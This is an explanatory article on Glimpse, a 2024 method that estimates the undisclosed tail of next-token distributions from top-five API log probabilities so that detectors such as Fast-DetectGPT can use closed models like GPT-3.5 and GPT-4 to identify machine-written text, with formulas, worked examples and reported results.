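# Glimpse: detecting machine-written text with proprietary language models

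## How token probabilities reveal machine-written text

Glimpse is an add-on that helps existing detectors identify text written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these detectors need probabilities that commercial language models compute but their owners do not disclose, and Glimpse estimates the missing ones. Guangsheng Bao, Yanbin Zhao, Juncai He and Yue Zhang released it in December 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Bao and Zhang were at Westlake University in China, Zhao at Shanghai Polytechnic University, and He at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia. Bao was also at Zhejiang University.

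Glimpse builds on a series of detectors from 2019 to 2023. Their published scores are for text from GPT-2, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and other models that much stronger ones have since replaced. The scores are useful for understanding why each method followed the last, but they are a poor guide to how well the detectors work on text from a model of late 2026.

### Probabilities, scores and errors

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to 1 and together are called the next-token distribution. In an example from *Glimpse* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the text so far is "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for the rest of the vocabulary. To write, the model picks a token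 from the distribution, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and starts again.

The same model can also compute how probable each token in an existing text was, given the text before it. Multiplying hundreds of these probabilities gives a tiny number, so detectors add their logarithms instead. The log probability of "Joe" is about −0.99 and that of "Donald" is about −2.21; the closer to zero, the more probable the token.

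Detection can involve two models, a source model that may have written the text and a scoring model whose probabilities the detector uses. If a student hands in an essay by GPT-4 and the teacher's software runs it through GPT-Neo, a small model that anyone can download, GPT-4 is the source model and GPT-Neo is the scoring model. The source and scoring models can be the same, but a teacher rarely knows which chatbot the student used.

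The detectors in this line of work are zero-shot, meaning that they are not trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. Each computes a single score for a text and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a detector gives three machine texts the scores 3.1, 2.4 and 0.9, and three human texts 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5. With a threshold of 1.0, it flags two of the three machine texts, a true positive rate of 67%, and one of the three human texts, a false positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 2.0 removes the false positive and still catches the same two machine texts, but in larger samples a higher threshold usually misses more machine texts.

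Researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The six texts above form nine machine-human pairs, and the machine text scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

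A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays at a 1% false positive rate will wrongly flag about a hundred, and few universities would accept many more than that. A detector therefore needs to catch a large share of machine texts at that rate. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made this point in *DNA-GPT*, and their results support it. On news articles by GPT-4, one version of their detector had an AUROC of 0.92 and caught 33% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, while another had a higher AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 12%.

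### From word ranks to rewriting

The simplest detectors rely on the fact that language models tend to produce likely words. Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) based three tests on this in *GLTR*. They reasoned that a system has to choose mostly from the top of its distribution to sound fluent, while people do not. One test measures the probability of each word, and another measures its rank. In the "President" example, "Joe" has rank 1 and "Donald" has rank 3. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, words from outside the top 100 appeared about 2.4 times as often in human texts as in machine texts.

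The remaining test uses entropy, which measures how unsure the model is before it sees the next word. Entropy is close to zero after "the United States of" and much higher after "President". Gehrmann and colleagues expected machine text to produce low entropy. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, found the opposite more often than not and treated high entropy as a sign of machine text. On later text from ChatGPT, low entropy again suggested machine text. Entropy is hard to use alone because its direction depends on which model wrote the text.

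Later work added log-rank, the average logarithm of the ranks, which makes the step from rank 1 to rank 2 count more than the step from 1,001 to 1,002. Mitchell and colleagues compared these measures on news articles generated by five open models, with each model scoring its own output. Log-rank had the highest average AUROC at 0.87, compared with 0.83 for average log probability (which most papers call likelihood), 0.76 for rank and 0.57 for entropy.

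All of these measures score only the text itself, so a plain account of a familiar subject will look probable whoever wrote it. DetectGPT, proposed by Mitchell and colleagues, therefore compares the text with variants of itself. It blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, fills the gaps with a second model (T5), and repeats this about 100 times. The scoring model then computes the log probability of the original and of every rewrite. If the original gets −250 and the rewrites average −262 with a standard deviation of 4, the score is 12/4 = 3. The method rests on the hypothesis that machine text sits near a peak of the model's probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely, whereas changes to a human text can make it more or less likely. DetectGPT raised the average AUROC on the same news articles to 0.97.

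DetectGPT needs about a hundred evaluations per text, and it works best when the scoring model is also the source model. For closed models, it also depends on what the owner's API (the interface through which other programs use the model) returns. Mitchell and colleagues could run DetectGPT on OpenAI's GPT-3 because its API reported log probabilities for a submitted text, but they could not run the rank, log-rank or entropy methods, which need the complete distribution.

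When ChatGPT came out, its API did not report token probabilities. DNA-GPT needs only the text that a model writes. It cuts the suspect text partway through, gives the model the first part, and has it write 10 or 20 new endings. It then counts how many sequences of four or more words the new endings share with the original. A model given the same opening tends to repeat itself, so a large overlap suggests that a machine wrote the text. The shared phrases also give a teacher more concrete evidence than a score alone. But generating ten endings is slow and expensive, and the user must know which model to test. The method also seems sensitive to how the text was generated. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) retested DNA-GPT and found that it did poorly unless the source model had kept closely to its most likely words. The paper attributes this partly to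 testing DNA-GPT in a setup far from the one it was designed for.

### Fast-DetectGPT

Three of the four people behind Glimpse had already worked on *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the detector most important to it, which appeared at ICLR 2024. Fast-DetectGPT kept DetectGPT's idea of comparing a text with its alternatives, but it compares single tokens. At each position, it keeps the preceding text fixed and compares the actual token with the tokens the model predicted.

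Take a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens, to which it gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Their log probabilities are −0.69, −1.39, −2.08 and −2.08. A token drawn at random from this distribution has an expected log probability of −1.21, which is the average of those four values weighted by the probabilities, and a standard deviation of 0.57. If the text has the likeliest token here, it beats the expectation by 0.52. If it has one of the two least likely tokens, it falls short by 0.87. For a whole text, the detector adds up these differences and divides by the standard deviation of the total:

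$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\log p(x)$ is the log probability of the text, $\mu$ is the sum of the expected values at all positions, and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the variances. Bao and colleagues call $d$ the conditional probability curvature. Small surpluses add up over many tokens, so a 200-token text whose log probability exceeds the expected value by just 0.14 per token, with the same spread as the toy example, scores about 3.4. In their experiments, machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0.

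The formula also combines two older measures. Since $-\mu$ is the total entropy, the numerator is likelihood plus entropy. Neither measure had done well alone on text from open models, but each makes up for what the other misses. A probable word adds more to the sum where the model spread its probability over many options than where one word was nearly certain.

Fast-DetectGPT is faster than DetectGPT because it leaves the context unchanged. DetectGPT changes words early in a text, which alters the probability of everything after them, so the model has to process each rewrite from the start. Fast-DetectGPT can take all its alternative words from the distributions that the model produces in one pass over the original text, or two passes, one per model, if a separate sampling model supplies the alternatives. In a test on news articles from five models, DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT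 took about 4 minutes, which is 340 times faster. Fast-DetectGPT was also more accurate. On stories by ChatGPT, it detected 87% of the machine-written texts at a 1% false positive rate.

But $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are sums over the entire vocabulary, and a few top probabilities do not determine them. In the "President" example, the three most likely tokens leave a probability of 0.28 unaccounted for. If three further tokens shared that 0.28 equally, the expected log probability would be −1.62, and "Joe", at −0.99, would exceed it by 0.62. If a thousand tokens shared it equally, the expectation would drop to −3.24, and "Joe" would exceed it by 2.25. So the same word, with the same three visible probabilities, could be weak or strong evidence of machine-written text. Customers of a closed model usually cannot look up the true figure, as anyone running an open model can.

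### White-box and black-box

Papers on detection divide methods into white-box and black-box but define the terms differently. In the Glimpse paper, the terms describe access to the scoring model. A white-box method such as Fast-DetectGPT needs full access to the model, while a black-box method uses it only through an API, as DNA-GPT does when it uses GPT-4 to generate new endings.

Other papers define white-box and black-box detection by access to the source model. *A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) calls detection white-box if the detector has access to the source model's output probabilities, even just the top five. The Fast-DetectGPT paper also defined the terms by the source model, so the same group changed its usage within about a year. Using GPT-Neo to score a text by GPT-4 is black-box detection in the Fast-DetectGPT paper but white-box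 detection in the Glimpse paper. DetectGPT running on GPT-3's API is black-box by the Glimpse definitions, but Mitchell and colleagues called it white-box because they could get log probabilities from the source model. The Glimpse definitions are more useful for understanding Glimpse because the obstacle it removes is lack of access to the scorer.

### Why use a closed model to score?

Fast-DetectGPT could detect GPT-4's text fairly well by scoring it with a small open model. But at the start of the Glimpse paper, Bao and colleagues report an average AUROC of only 0.91 on text from GPT-4, compared with 0.99 on text from five open models. They suspected that small scoring models assign different probabilities from large source models, so GPT-Neo may give lower probabilities to words that were likely choices for GPT-4. A scoring model of GPT-4's own class should therefore do better.

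The gap between 0.99 and 0.91 shrinks, but does not disappear, when the scoring method and the kind of text are the same. According to the Fast-DetectGPT results, the 0.99 comes from runs in which each open model scored its own text. The 0.91 comes from a fixed pair of small models, with GPT-Neo for scoring and GPT-J for sampling. That pair averaged 0.97 on the five open models, one of which was GPT-Neo itself. The GPT-4 average also includes biomedical answers, its hardest category, while the open-model average does not. On the two kinds of text that both averages include, the fixed pair dropped from 0.95 on the open models to 0.91 on GPT-4 for news, and from 0.98 to 0.96 for stories.

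Other results in the Fast-DetectGPT paper are better evidence for a mismatch. On news articles written by Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.93 when Llama 2 scored its own text and 0.70 when the fixed pair did. The paper lists both ChatGPT and GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, but the fixed pair did better on ChatGPT (0.96) than on GPT-3 (0.87), so size alone does not explain such drops. Bao and colleagues speculated that ChatGPT's additional training on instructions and human feedback had pushed it towards high-probability tokens.

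A newer scoring model does not automatically help either. On a mix of news, stories and biomedical answers by GPT-4, the Glimpse paper reports scores of 0.90 for the old GPT-Neo pair, 0.73 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, 0.69 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 0.57 for Phi-2, which is about as large as GPT-Neo. The comparison is not quite even, since the newer models seem to have worked without a separate sampling model. If the mismatch idea is right, though it was offered as speculation, detection must depend on how closely the scorer's predictions match the source's, and a larger or newer model does not guarantee a closer match.

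The natural way to test this was to score text with the large closed models, but their APIs didn't return all the probabilities Fast-DetectGPT needs. Some did return the probability of each token in a submitted text, and those of a few of the most likely alternatives at that position. Glimpse uses these to estimate how the rest of the probability is distributed, and the detector can then run on the completed distribution much as it would on an open model's.

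## Computing a Glimpse score from an API's partial output

Glimpse keeps the Fast-DetectGPT score and replaces only the full next-token distribution with an estimate. The log probability of the text comes directly from the API, so errors in the estimate affect only the expected value $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$.

### From the API request to a score

The user first sends the whole text to the scoring model without requesting any new text. OpenAI's *Create completion* reference page describes one interface that allows this, using three settings. "Echo" returns the submitted text, "max_tokens" limits the amount of new text and can be zero, and "logprobs" adds log probabilities. Bao and colleagues used this interface through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, with a short prompt before the text.

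For each position, the API returns the log probabilities of the actual token and of the K most likely tokens (the top-K probabilities). OpenAI allows a K of at most 5. If the actual token is not among those five, the API returns its log probability as a sixth number. A 200-token text therefore yields at most 1,200 numbers, while the full distributions would contain 20 million with a 100,000-token vocabulary.

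Glimpse then builds a rank list for each position, which runs from the most likely token downwards and stops after M entries. The first K entries are the probabilities from the API, and the rest are estimates. If $p(k)$ is the probability at rank $k$, the expected log probability at position $j$ and its variance are

$$\mu_j = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p(k)\log p(k), \qquad \sigma_j^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{M} p(k)\log^2 p(k) - \mu_j^2$$

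Fast-DetectGPT by default approximates these two quantities by drawing 10,000 random alternatives. Bao and colleagues found that exact sums gave almost the same accuracy and made detection about 10% faster, and Glimpse uses the sums. Adding up over all positions gives the score:

$$d = \frac{\sum_j \left(\log p(x_j) - \mu_j\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}}$$

Here $x_j$ is the actual token at position $j$. The user then compares $d$ with a threshold. Glimpse needs only one request per text, so it costs much less than DNA-GPT, which generates ten new endings. On three sets of texts, Bao and colleagues measured 462 seconds for Glimpse and 1,911 for DNA-GPT, which also cost about ten times as much.

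The sums for $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ depend only on the probabilities, not on which tokens have them. If the fourth most likely token after "President" has a probability of 0.08, it adds 0.08 × log 0.08 to the mean, whichever token it is. Glimpse therefore only has to estimate how quickly the probabilities shrink with rank, which is far easier than matching 100,000 tokens to their probabilities.

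This shortcut works only if the same model supplies the alternative tokens and scores them. When a separate sampling model supplies the alternatives, as GPT-J does for GPT-Neo, the mean becomes $\sum q(v)\log p(v)$, where $q(v)$ and $p(v)$ are the sampling and scoring models' probabilities for token $v$. Computing this sum requires matching the two models' lists token by token, which is impossible for the estimated entries because they aren't assigned to specific tokens.

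The formula for $d$ also shows why long texts are easier to judge. Suppose each token in a machine text beats its expected log probability by $\delta$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$. Over $n$ tokens, the surplus adds up to $n\delta$ but the standard deviation grows only to $s\sqrt{n}$, so

$$d = \frac{n\delta}{s\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\delta}{s}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.2 and $s$ = 1.12, a text of 100 tokens scores 1.8 and a text of 400 tokens scores 3.6. A human text with no such surplus scores around 0 at any length. A fixed threshold therefore misses a larger share of short machine texts than of long ones. This fits the results for the original Fast-DetectGPT, whose accuracy rose steadily when Bao and colleagues gave it longer passages from stories.

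The effect of a constant error in the estimated mean also grows with the square root of the text's length. If one way of filling in the list puts $\mu_j$ 0.1 lower than another at every position, all scores shift upwards, and the shift is twice as large at 400 tokens as at 100. A threshold set with one estimator may therefore be wrong for another, even if both rank texts equally well.

### Geometric decay

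Bao and colleagues tried three ways of estimating the missing part of the list, or tail. All three keep the top-K probabilities exactly as the API returned them. Fitting a smooth curve to the whole list would have been the more usual approach, but it would have replaced known values with approximate ones. The probability left over for the tail is

$$p_{\text{rest}} = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)$$

The simplest estimator assumes that each further probability is a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the one before:

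$$p(k) = p_K\,\lambda^{k-K} \quad \text{for } k = K+1, \dots, M$$

Here $p_K$ is the last known probability. In a very long list, the tail adds up to $p_K\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. Setting this equal to $p_{\text{rest}}$ gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{p_{\text{rest}}}{p_K + p_{\text{rest}}}$$

In the "President" example, the known probabilities are 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, so K = 3 and $p_{\text{rest}}$ = 0.28. The decay factor is 0.28/0.39 ≈ 0.718, and the list continues with 0.079, 0.057, 0.041, 0.029 and so on. With natural logarithms, the three known tokens and the tail each contribute −0.95 to the mean, which is −1.90. The variance is 1.26 and the standard deviation is 1.12. "Joe" has a log probability of −0.99, which is (−0.99 + 1.90)/1.12 ≈ 0.81 standard deviations above the mean.

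Setting the tail to zero gives a mean of −0.95, and "Joe" scores −0.06. This score must be wrong because "Joe" is the most likely token, which can never be below average. The error occurs because the remaining probabilities add up to only 0.72 instead of 1. It is largest where the model is least sure of the next word, which is where choosing a likely word should count most.

The formula for $\lambda$ is slightly off when the list is too short for the tail to fade out. In that case, Glimpse repeats the following correction until $\lambda$ stops changing:

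$$\lambda_{t+1} = 1 - \frac{\left(\lambda_t - \lambda_t^{\,M-K+1}\right)p_K}{p_{\text{rest}}}$$

In the "President" example with M = 1,000, the extra term is negligible. It matters when the last known probability is tiny and much of the total probability is still unassigned. Suppose the fifth token has a probability of 0.001 and 0.28 is left over. A list of 100 entries has room for 95 more tokens. Even if each were as likely as the fifth, their probabilities would add up to only 0.095, so no decay factor below 1 can account for the remainder. A list of 1,000 entries has enough room for the tokens to add up to 0.28.

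### Zipfian decay and a small network

The second estimator borrows from Zipf's law, the observation that a word's frequency in a language is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. It assumes that the probabilities after a given context follow a similar pattern:

$$p(k) = p_K\left(\frac{\beta}{k-K+\beta}\right)^{\alpha} \quad \text{for } k = K+1, \dots, M$$

Many pairs of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would give the tail the right total, so Glimpse prefers values close to those typical of English word frequencies, $\alpha$ = 1 and $\beta$ = 2.7. It chooses the pair that minimises

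$$(S - r)^2 + (\alpha-1)^2 + 0.001\,(\beta-2.7)^2, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{M-K}\left(1+\frac{i}{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $r = p_{\text{rest}}/p_K$ is the total probability the tail should have, as a multiple of the last known probability, and $S$ is the total a given pair produces, in the same units.

The small weight of 0.001 lets $\beta$ vary much more freely than $\alpha$. To save time, Bao and colleagues computed $S$ in advance for 10,000 pairs, with $\alpha$ up to 10 in steps of 0.1 and $\beta$ up to 20 in steps of 0.2. At each position, Glimpse searches these pairs for the one with the smallest loss.

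For "President" with M = 100, the best pair in the table is $\alpha$ = 0.9 and $\beta$ = 0.4. With this pair, the list continues with 0.036, 0.022 and 0.016. It drops faster than the geometric list at first but then flattens out, and the hundredth token still has a probability of about 0.0008. The total is 1.004 instead of 1 because the loss penalises a wrong total without ruling it out, and the table doesn't include every possible pair.

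The third estimator is a neural network with one hidden layer, which makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. It takes the logarithms of the top-K probabilities and predicts how to divide $p_{\text{rest}}$ among the remaining ranks:

$$p(k) = p_{\text{rest}} \cdot \text{softmax}\left(\text{MLP}(\log p_1, \dots, \log p_K)\right)_{k-K}$$

The softmax function turns the network's outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. Bao and colleagues trained the network on complete distributions from GPT-Neo-2.7B and then applied it to closed models. Its predictions generally decrease with rank because the training examples did, but nothing guarantees this.

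One simpler option is to put all the missing probability into a single "other" entry, as in *Certain but not Probable?* (2025), a paper on how sure language models are of their outputs. The table below applies this and the other methods to "President" and, in the last column, to a much less likely word with a probability of 0.002.

| Treatment of the tail | Mean | Standard deviation | Score of "Joe" | Score of the unlikely word |
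|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −0.95 | 0.69 | −0.06 | −7.6 |
| One "other" entry | −1.31 | 0.36 | +0.88 | −13.6 |
| Geometric | −1.90 | 1.12 | +0.81 | −3.8 |
| Zipfian, M = 100 | −2.44 | 1.90 | +0.76 | −2.0 |

The geometric and Zipfian lists give "Joe" nearly the same score, because the longer Zipfian tail both lowers the mean and widens the spread. Their scores for the unlikely word differ much more, because a rare word is less surprising if the model spread its remaining probability over many rare words.

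The geometric estimate of −1.90 is near the upper end of the possible range, which runs from −3.24 to −1.61. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the missing entropy is greatest when all the remaining tokens are equally likely. Sharing the 0.28 equally among about a thousand tokens gives the lower end of −3.24. Packing it into as few tokens as possible, with none above 0.11, gives −1.61.

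### What the tests say about the estimators

Estimating the tail works better than ignoring it. Bao and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model on news, stories and biomedical answers from five source models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The average AUROC was 0.9630 with the geometric tail and 0.9311 with the tail set to zero, which means the share of machine-human pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 3.7% to 6.9%. The detector with no tail was still far better than guessing, so the top five probabilities carry most of the useful information.

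The choice of estimator matters much less. In the table below, the first column of results averages 15 tests, one for each combination of text type and source model. The other two columns average over the source models on Mix3, which pools the three types of text.

| Tail | GPT-3.5 scoring, separate tests | GPT-3.5 scoring, Mix3 | GPT-4 scoring, Mix3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.955 |
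| Zipfian | 0.962 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Network | 0.963 | 0.948 | 0.958 |

Geometric decay had a small lead on the pooled texts with GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, but not with GPT-4. It did best on stories and biomedical answers, Zipfian decay did best on news, and the network was in between. Each separate test had only 150 human and 150 machine texts, so differences of a few thousandths mean little. Geometric decay is the natural first choice because it needs no training or lookup table.

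A more accurate estimate of the distribution does not always improve detection. Bao and colleagues tested the estimates with GPT-Neo-2.7B as the scoring model, since anyone can read its true distributions. They measured the gap between estimated and true distributions by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The network's estimates were closest to the true distributions, and those from geometric decay were furthest away. But on news articles by GPT-4, geometric decay detected machine text at least as well as the other estimators. Within each estimator, a closer fit went with a higher AUROC for Fast-DetectGPT and log-rank. Both detectors were also nearly as accurate with the estimates as with the true distributions.

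This comparison favours the network, because GPT-Neo-2.7B is also the model it was trained on. It is weak evidence of how well any of the estimators fit GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, whose full distributions outsiders can't see. Bao and colleagues found that larger models tend to give more probability to the top-ranked token and less to those ranked below it, so a network trained on GPT-Neo may estimate a tail that is too heavy or too light for a larger model.

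### How many probabilities, and how long a list

Bao and colleagues use K = 5 by default, although they describe K = 3 as typical when they introduce the method. With geometric decay, more known probabilities generally improved detection of GPT-4's text. Results with the other estimators were less regular. With GPT-4 as the scoring model and the network estimating the tail, both Fast-DetectGPT and log-rank did best with one known probability.

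The "President" example shows that one probability can be enough. From 0.37 alone, geometric decay predicts 0.23 and 0.15 for the next two tokens, where the true values are 0.24 and 0.11. The estimated mean is −1.78 instead of −1.90, and "Joe" scores 0.79 instead of 0.81. The estimate will be less accurate at other positions, for instance when two words are almost equally likely and no others are plausible.

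The tail would hardly matter if the API returned many more probabilities. *HALT* (2026), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models, and it rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which uses entropy to predict whether a model's answers are correct, found that using the top 20 instead of the full vocabulary of one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, typically changed the AUROC by about 0.002. Neither paper tested the detection of machine-written text, but their results suggest that Glimpse is useful mainly because the API it relies on returns only the top five probabilities.

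The best list length depends on the estimator. On GPT-4's text, Bao and colleagues found that geometric decay improved steadily as M grew, and they set M to 1,000. In the "President" example, going from 100 entries to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because the geometric tail is close to zero by rank 50. The gain must come from positions where the probabilities fall too slowly for a short list to hold them all.

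With Zipfian decay, a longer list made Fast-DetectGPT worse and log-rank better. The network seemed to behave similarly, though Bao and colleagues tried only lists of 100 and 1,000 because each length requires new training. Both estimators use M = 100 by default. These experiments used the same collections of news, stories and biomedical answers as the main results, so the defaults may suit those texts slightly better than others.

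### Which detectors can use the completed list

Once the list is complete, the entropy at each position is $-\mu_j$. Rank and log-rank take one more step, because the API does not provide the rank of a token outside the top K. Glimpse finds the entry whose probability is closest to the token's and uses that entry's rank. A word with a probability of 0.03 after "President" gets rank 7 from the geometric list but rank 4 from the Zipfian one.

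Bao and colleagues compared these measures on Mix3, using GPT-Neo-2.7B with its true distributions and GPT-3.5 with geometric decay. The average AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.81 for rank and from 0.83 to 0.87 for log-rank. For entropy it fell from 0.36 to 0.31, but if low entropy is taken as the sign of machine text, the figures become 0.64 and 0.69, which is an improvement. Plain likelihood with GPT-3.5 also reached 0.87, and it needs only the log probability of each actual token, so a user of the same API could do about as well as log-rank without Glimpse. Fast-DetectGPT gained much more from Glimpse, reaching 0.95.

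In the tests on GPT-Neo-2.7B, Rank worked better with estimated distributions than with the true ones, and it improved as the estimates got worse. This may be because the average rank depends heavily on a few very rare words. A token with a probability of 0.00001 might have a rank in the thousands in the true distribution, but its rank in the geometric list for "President" is about 31. The estimate may therefore help by limiting the influence of extreme ranks, much as taking logarithms does.

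Bao and colleagues expect Glimpse to work with several detectors they did not test. That seems right for LRR, which combines log probability with log-rank. It is less clear for Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) built from two similar language models in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. Binoculars divides how unlikely a text is under one model by how unlikely that model's predictions are under the other. The second quantity multiplies each token's probability under one model by its log probability under the other, and Hans and colleagues note that the two models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Glimpse's estimated tail probabilities are not matched to specific tokens, so adapting Binoculars would require a further assumption about which tokens in the two tails correspond.

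Glimpse can't help detectors that rely on a model's internal representations. Bao and colleagues give the example of PHD (persistent homology dimension), which Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023). PHD runs a text through RoBERTa, a small open model, which turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the token in its context. PHD treats these embeddings as points in space and measures how the total length of the shortest network connecting them grows as more points are included. From this it estimates how many dimensions the points fill. Tulchinskii and colleagues found about nine dimensions for human text in several languages with alphabets, and about 1.5 fewer for machine text. PHD doesn't use next-token probabilities, so it can't use the rank list that Glimpse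 completes.

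## Choosing a scoring model and a threshold from the reported results

Bao and colleagues ran most of their tests on English news articles, stories and biomedical answers, with 150 randomly chosen human texts of each type. Each of the five source models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote a counterpart to every human text. For news articles and stories, the model continued from the first 30 tokens of the human text. For biomedical answers, it answered the same question.

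Bao and colleagues tested Glimpse with four OpenAI models as scorers. Babbage and Davinci are base models, which continue a text, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had further training as chat assistants. For comparison, they also ran the commercial detector GPTZero, Fast-DetectGPT on open models, and the older detectors, from likelihood to DNA-GPT. They repeated each main experiment three times and reported the median.

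### Which scoring model did best

The table gives the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT on the pooled texts of Mix3. The first column is the open baseline, GPT-Neo with GPT-J as its sampling model. The other columns use Glimpse with geometric decay.

| Source model | GPT-Neo | Babbage | Davinci | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.913 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
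| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.982 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.860 | 0.924 | 0.895 |
| Average | 0.9057 | 0.9191 | 0.9369 | 0.9537 | 0.9554 |

Bao and colleagues summarise the gain from GPT-3.5 as 51%. This is the share of the gap between the open baseline and a perfect score that GPT-3.5 closed:

$$\frac{0.9537 - 0.9057}{1 - 0.9057} = \frac{0.0480}{0.0943} \approx 0.51$$

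The baseline ranked 9.4% of machine-human pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.6% for GPT-3.5. The gain was largest on Gemini's text, at 61% according to Bao and colleagues.

The average AUROCs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.002, which is too little to show that either is the better scoring model. With 450 texts of each kind, a single AUROC of about 0.95 has a standard error of roughly 0.007. A user who doesn't know the source model might prefer GPT-3.5 because its lowest AUROC, 0.924 on Gemini's text, is higher than GPT-4's lowest, 0.895.

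Babbage adds much less. Bao and colleagues write that it beat the open baseline on all five source models, but in their results it scored slightly lower on GPT-4's text (0.8974 against 0.8999). That is still a good result for a model they list at 1.3 billion parameters, half the size of GPT-Neo.

Glimpse was also more accurate than the slower and costlier DNA-GPT, which averaged 0.790 with GPT-3.5. On news written by GPT-4, GPTZero scored 0.982, ahead of Glimpse with GPT-4 at 0.967. But it did worse on stories and biomedical answers, and its pooled score was 0.901. Bao and colleagues ran GPTZero only on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

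### Do models recognise their own text?

Bao and colleagues conclude that the latest models can detect their own outputs and "may be the best shield against themselves", but their experiments test this for only two models. GPT-4 was clearly the best scorer of its own text, at 0.965 compared with 0.941 for GPT-3.5. But on text from ChatGPT, which ran on a version of GPT-3.5, GPT-3.5 scored 0.9766, barely above the smaller Babbage at 0.9764.

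Claude and Gemini were not used as scoring models, so the results don't show whether they would detect their own text better than OpenAI's models did. GPT-3.5 also beat the stronger GPT-4 on Gemini's text. The results better support Bao and colleagues' broader claim that a large model can detect text from many sources well.

### The effect of the prompt

GPT-4's good results as a scoring model depend on the prompt placed before the text being tested. Bao and colleagues wrote several prompts that tell the model to act as an author and complete an article. The longer ones add a statement from a writer who introduces the text as an example of their work. When GPT-4 scored text by GPT-4, its average AUROC over the three types of text was 0.7289 with no prompt and 0.9682 with the best one. The open baseline, a small free model, averaged 0.906 on the same texts, so GPT-4 without a prompt would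 have been a much worse choice.

GPT-3.5 was less sensitive to the prompt, rising from 0.9071 without one to 0.9589 with the simplest one. Babbage and Davinci hardly changed. This may be because a chat model processes a bare article as a user's message. Its probabilities would then resemble those it uses to generate text only if the prompt presented the article as work in progress. A base model continues any text it gets, so the prompt would matter less.

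Bao and colleagues compared the prompts on the same GPT-4 texts that appear in the main results. The best prompt may therefore have done well on them partly by chance, and GPT-4's score on its own text is probably a little too high. They tried only five prompts, including the empty one, so a better one may exist.

It is unclear whether the open models received a prompt. Bao and colleagues used one prompt for GPT-4 and another for "other scoring models", but neither the paper nor the instructions for their code make clear whether these include the open ones. This affects how to interpret the weak average of 0.7868 for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Llama 3 may have had the same problem as GPT-4 if they used a chat version without a prompt, but a prompt would probably have made little difference to the base version.

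### Setting a threshold

Anyone using one of these detectors has to choose a threshold, the score above which they will act. The safest way is to score human texts similar to the ones being checked, using the same model, prompt and estimator, and choose a threshold that few of them exceed. With 1,000 human essays, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score gives a 1% false positive rate on those essays.

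A threshold chosen for one scoring model does not carry over to another. In Bao and colleagues' Glimpse demo, which uses Davinci, a score of −0.36 corresponds to a 69% probability that a machine wrote the text. In their demo for the original Fast-DetectGPT, which uses GPT-J, a score of 1.93 corresponds to 87%. With a threshold of 1.0, a detector would flag only the second text, even though both are more likely than not to be machine-written.

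Thresholds also depend on the type of text. The next table shows accuracy, the share of all texts classified correctly, in telling ChatGPT text from human text. Half the texts are human-written, so guessing gives 0.5. In the first column of results, each type of text has its own best threshold. In the second, all three types share one. The last column is closest to real use, because the threshold is set on two types and tested on the third.

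| Scoring model | Own threshold | Shared threshold | Threshold from other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo with GPT-J | 0.917 | 0.878 | 0.831 |
| Babbage | 0.936 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.902 |
| GPT-4 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.897 |

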